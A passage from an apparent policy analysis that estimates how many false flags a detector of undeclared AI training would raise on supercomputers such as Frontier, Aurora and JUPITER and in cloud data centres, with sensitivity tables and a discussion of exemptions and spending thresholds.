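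| Setting and case | AI share | False-positive rate | Jobs a year | False flags a year | Node-hours affected | Review staff-hours* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, low | 14% | 0.15%* | 330,000 | 430 | 94,000 | 860 |
| Frontier, middle | 9% | 3.06%* | 390,000* | 10,900 | 2.0 million | 22,000 |
| Frontier, high | 5%* | 17%* | 800,000* | 129,000 | 11.7 million | 258,000 |
| Aurora, low | 33% | 0.15%* | 150,000* | 150 | 50,000* | 300 |
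| Aurora, middle | 17% | 3.06%* | 300,000* | 7,600 | 1.3 million* | 15,000 |
| Aurora, high | 10%* | 17%* | 600,000* | 92,000 | 7.7 million* | 184,000 |
| JUPITER, low | 41%* | 0.15%* | 100,000* | 90 | 39,000* | 180 |
| JUPITER, middle | 20%* | 3.06%* | 250,000* | 6,100 | 1.1 million* | 12,000 |
| JUPITER, high | 7% | 17%* | 1,300,000* | 206,000 | 7.0 million* | 412,000 |
| Cloud, low | 99.8%* | 0.15%* | 400 million* | 1,200 | 240,000 H100-hours* | 2,400 |
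| Cloud, middle | 99%* | 3.06%* | 800 million* | 245,000 | 24 million H100-hours* | 490,000 |
| Cloud, high | 95%* | 17%* | 1,600 million* | 13.6 million | 680 million H100-hours* | 27 million |

All three false-positive rates come from tests on other kinds of work. Kimpson and colleagues found the lowest, 0.15%, in day-long runs of simulated inference. The highest, 17%, is the error rate that a perfect score on 16 non-AI programs could not rule out. The AI shares are shares of hours, so the table is also based on the assumption that AI jobs are about as large as the others. This matters little on the science machines, because most jobs there are non-AI under every estimate.

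The node-hours column multiplies the hours of non-AI work by the false-positive rate, so it doesn't depend on the number of jobs. This assumes that flagged jobs are of average size. The column shows how much work would be flagged, but the work lost could be much less, even if the verifier suspended every flagged job. Under the assumptions in *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency*, a job on 2,000 Frontier nodes should save its state about once an hour. Stopping one without warning would therefore waste about 1,000 node-hours on average, however long the job had been running.

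The last column is based on two staff-hours for each flagged job, enough to look up the project, write to the researchers and read their answer. Frontier's middle case has 30 false flags a day, and reviewing them would take about 13 full-time people working 1,700 hours a year each. At Erbacher's pace of twelve alarms an hour, or five minutes each, it would take half of one person's time. But five minutes is hardly enough to work out what a plasma simulation was doing, so the slower pace is more realistic for any flag that nobody has explained before.

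The low and high cases are probably too extreme, because they require every input to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, combining them around Frontier's middle value by adding the squares of their logarithms narrows the range from 430–129,000 to about 530–70,000. The top of that range is still more than 100 times the bottom, and nearly all of the spread comes from the false-positive rate.

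The table leaves out cloud inference, which would add far more false flags than simulation does. If half of the AI jobs in the middle case are inference and the classifier flags 3.06% of them, it would produce 12 million false flags a year on inference, about 50 times the number on simulations. A company serving a chatbot would probably have the staff to deal with its false flags, but a four-person chemistry group might not.

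### What changes the number most

This table starts from Frontier's middle case and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | False flags a year |
|---|---|
| None | 10,900 |
| False-positive rate of 0.15% | 530 |
| False-positive rate of 17% | 60,000 |
| Only undeclared frontier-scale training counts as the target | 46,000 |
| One flagged window is enough, windows are independent, jobs last an hour | 346,000 |
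| Only jobs on at least a fifth of the nodes | about 80 |
| AI share doubles to 18% | 9,800 |

The false-positive rate for scientific programs is the biggest uncertainty, and the one that new measurements could reduce most easily. Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest it could be much lower than 3.06%. When their classifier was trained on data from all nine chip models, it made no mistakes on new runs of undisguised workloads. That is encouraging for a centre whose common programs are in the training data, but most of Frontier's programs would not be.

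Testing the detector on a modest number of real jobs would help a great deal. *HPC Digital Twins for Evaluating Scheduling Policies* (2025) uses a private set of power and temperature records from 1,238 Frontier jobs, but those readings are too infrequent for a training detector. If the detector were tested on more frequent readings from the same number of jobs and wrongly flagged 38 of them, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate would be about 2.1% to 4.0%. Frontier would then have roughly 7,500 to 14,200 false flags a year. The interval assumes a random sample of unrelated jobs, and would be wider if many of them came from the same few projects.

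#### The target

In the middle case, Frontier runs about 35,000 training jobs a year, and the classifier flags about 34,700 of them. Under a rule that covers all training, those flags are correct and precision is 76%. Under the narrow rule, they also count as false, so there are about four times as many false flags.

Centres could prevent most of the extra false flags by declaring their training projects in advance. If declarations covered 95% of the lawful training jobs and the verifier set those jobs aside, false flags would drop from about 46,000 to 12,600. Most of the remaining false flags would again come from simulations that the detector mistook for training.

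#### One window or many

At a false-positive rate of 3.06% per window, a harmless 12-hour job would have about 44 of its 1,440 windows flagged. Rahman and Tajdari use overlapping windows that start every 15 seconds, which would raise the count to about 88. If errors were independent and one flagged window were enough to flag a job, the verifier would flag nearly every 12-hour job, 98% of hour-long jobs and 46% of ten-minute jobs. Xu and colleagues found that 91% of Polaris jobs finished within an hour, so some would avoid a flag because they are short. But even if every non-AI job on Frontier lasted only ten minutes, there would be 164,000 false flags a year.

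If all windows of a job agree instead, which is probably closer to the truth, the number returns to 10,900. Until this is settled, no careful verifier would flag a job based on a single window, because requiring many flagged windows has almost no downside when the target is a run that lasts for weeks.

#### Large jobs only

Limiting the search to large jobs removes nearly all false flags but less than half of the node-hours they affect. If large jobs average 15,000 node-hours each, only about 2,800 a year use at least a fifth of Frontier's nodes. At a false-flag rate of 3.06%, about 80 of them would be wrongly flagged. They would account for 1.2 million node-hours, compared with 2.0 million for all false flags in the middle case.

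A milder limit, which ignores jobs that request eight nodes or fewer, would also work well. On Polaris, these made up 69% of jobs but less than 6% of the processor-hours requested, according to Xu and colleagues. If Frontier's jobs followed the same pattern, this limit would cut its false flags from 10,900 to about 3,400 while monitoring 94% of the hours. Monitoring only the largest 5% of jobs would cut the flags to about 550 and still cover about 65% of the hours.

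Because a developer could split a long run into many small jobs, the verifier would have to apply any size limit to each project's total hours. Many simulation projects made up of small jobs would then exceed the limit, since 5,000 small jobs can use as many hours as a few large runs. But the verifier would have to ask about only one project instead of 5,000 jobs.

#### A rising AI share

Doubling the AI share from 9% to 18% reduces Frontier's false flags by only a tenth and raises precision from 76% to 88%.

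The number of false flags depends more on the kind of AI in use than on the amount. Suppose the classifier flags 2% of ordinary simulations but 17% of simulations that run a trained model inside them (code C), and that code C makes up 6% of Frontier's jobs, about its share of INCITE hours there. The total is 10,600 false flags, close to the middle case. If code C grows to 18% of jobs by replacing ordinary simulations, the total rises to 17,600, even if no more jobs train models than before. The two flag rates are invented, but a rise is plausible because learned force fields are spreading.

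Inference could have a similar effect. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *2025 Annual Report* describes the centre's first large-scale inference service, which gives researchers access to language models and other large models on the centre's own systems. If the service's work appears as ordinary jobs, it will raise the AI share and may raise the number of false flags, because classifiers seem to mistake inference for training more easily than they mistake simulation for training. A centre could largely avoid this by giving the service its own nodes and telling the verifier which they are.

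### When one program causes nearly all the errors

A detector with an average false-positive rate of 3.06% can work almost perfectly for most scientists and fail completely for a few. For example, in Frontier's middle case of about 355,000 non-AI jobs a year, one fluid-flow program accounts for 3% of the jobs, or 10,650. The detector flags all of them because the program pauses about once a second to exchange data. For all other programs, the false-positive rate is 0.06%, which adds about 210 false flags.

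The total is 10,860 and precision is 76%, both the same as if the errors were spread evenly. An audit of 100 randomly chosen simulation jobs would find about three wrongly flagged in either case, so the verifier could easily conclude that the errors were scattered and tolerable.

If half of the program's jobs belong to one research group, that group gets 5,300 flags a year, or about 15 a day, all of them false. Answering them at an hour each would take three people working full time. All the machine's users outside the program together get a little over one flag every two days.

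This much concentration is realistic. *Unveiling User Behavior on Summit Login Nodes as a User* (2022) found that 29 people, about 1.4% of the users in its records, submitted more than half of all jobs on Summit and used more than 82% of the node-hours. The study also describes more than 1,100 jobs of the same size, at about 4,300 node-hours each. If a detector misread that set of jobs, it would wrongly flag 4.7 million node-hours, more than twice the middle-case total for all of Frontier. *FAIR-Compute* (2026) reports a similar imbalance on Anvil, an academic cluster where a few accounts submit a disproportionate share of jobs.

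Jobs also arrive in bursts, which makes it harder to staff the review of clustered errors. On Polaris, Xu and colleagues found an average of 420 new jobs a day, with peaks above 1,250. A group preparing for a conference might submit a month's worth of runs in a weekend, leaving reviewers with hundreds of nearly identical cases on Monday.

The verifier can find the problem by calculating the flag rate for each project and program instead of for the whole machine. It could then investigate the group's first 20 flags properly and check a random 1 in 50 of the rest. That would reduce the work from 5,300 inquiries a year to about 126, and from 10,600 staff-hours to roughly 250. The random checks are necessary because a group that knew its flags went unread could start training a model under the same program name.

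If such an exemption ended once the fluid-flow program exceeded its normal hours, it would leave room to hide less than a tenth of a frontier-scale training run. The program uses about 2 million node-hours a year in this example, if its jobs are of average size, while a run of 10^26 operations would need about 23 million on Frontier. The exemption would still leave plenty of room for smaller training runs, so a verifier enforcing a rule against all training would need a stricter limit.

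The people most affected would still have good reason to object after this repair. They would face about 126 inquiries a year, far more than most groups, because of the timing of their program's data exchange. To avoid inquiries, they might slow the program down or change that timing, which would waste computing time and is also what somebody hiding a training run would do.

### Does it matter, if everyone knows who owns the machine?

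One objection is that a base rate for Frontier is unnecessary. The US government owns the machine, the award list is public, and a frontier-scale run would take about a third of the machine's yearly hours. A regulator could exempt the well-known science machines and use the detector elsewhere, so there would be no false flags at Frontier, Aurora or JUPITER.

This is largely right for a national regulator checking private companies. The three machines held less than 1% of the world's running AI computing power at the end of 2025, so exempting them leaves very little of it unchecked. But the exemption still depends on a base rate, because the regulator is judging that undeclared frontier-scale training at these centres is so rare that almost any flag would be false.

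Knowing who owns a computer is less reassuring under an international agreement. Rahman and Tajdari describe two kinds of evader, one of which is an operator who owns the hardware and hides training from an outside regulator. A government laboratory could do this, and a foreign inspector would have little reason to accept the government's word that its largest computers only run climate models. The inspector would want some check on those computers, which would again produce false flags.

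The objection also has to cover many more than three machines. The public dataset that *FAIR-Compute* uses has roughly 20.9 million jobs from 75 months, or 3.3 million a year. If none of them were training jobs, a 3.06% false-flag rate would produce about 102,000 false flags a year, more than the middle cases for Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER combined. Many of the jobs probably never used an accelerator, so the real number would be lower. A minimum machine size would exempt most university clusters more simply than a list of trusted owners.

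In shared clouds, ownership doesn't show what a job is for, because Amazon, Google or Microsoft owns the building whether the tenant is simulating a protein or training a language model. In the middle cases, exempting the three science machines removes 24,600 false flags a year, about 9% of the total, and leaves 245,000 in the cloud. The cloud figure depends heavily on the assumed size of a job. If cloud simulations averaged 1,000 H100-hours instead of 100, the cloud would produce about 24,500 false flags a year, and the exemption would remove about half of the total.

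Cloud companies know their customers, so a verifier could use the customer's identity in place of the owner's. But a customer's identity is a weaker guide to the work than a supercomputer's ownership, because traditional supercomputing customers spend nearly half of their cloud time on AI. A drug company might simulate how molecules bind and then train a model on the results, using the same account and the same rented chips. If it ran 1,000 jobs and half were training, the classifier would correctly flag about 495 and wrongly flag about 15 of the others, and the verifier couldn't use the company's name to tell which flags were wrong.

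Knowing the customer helps even less if the detector reads the power meter for the whole building. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a site where one main workload has 90% of the peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. A cloud building may have many tenants and no main workload. If one tenant's simulation triggered the detector, the verifier would know only that something in the building was drawing power in a pattern like training, and might have to question several customers to find the source. It could avoid that with a separate meter for each row of machines, or with the provider's records of which customers were using which machines, if it trusted them.

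For a frontier-scale rule, filtering cloud customers by how much they spend works better than filtering them by who they are. At an H100's peak 8-bit speed, 10^26 operations take about 14 million H100-hours, which would cost $24 million at the $1.70 an hour that OpenAI appears to have paid in 2025. The actual cost would be higher, because real training is slower than peak speed and most customers pay more per hour. A verifier could therefore ignore flags on any customer who uses less than 14 million H100-hours a year. Nearly every academic group in the cloud would use less than that, though some large drug companies might not.

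A developer could stay under the limit by dividing a run among ten accounts at different providers, each using 1.4 million H100-hours. To catch this, the verifier could cut the limit to a tenth, or about $2.4 million a year, but it would then falsely flag more of the companies that run simulations. Or it could keep the higher limit and ask providers to share enough information to link related accounts. Fewer scientists would then face inquiries, but competing cloud companies would have to compare their customer lists.
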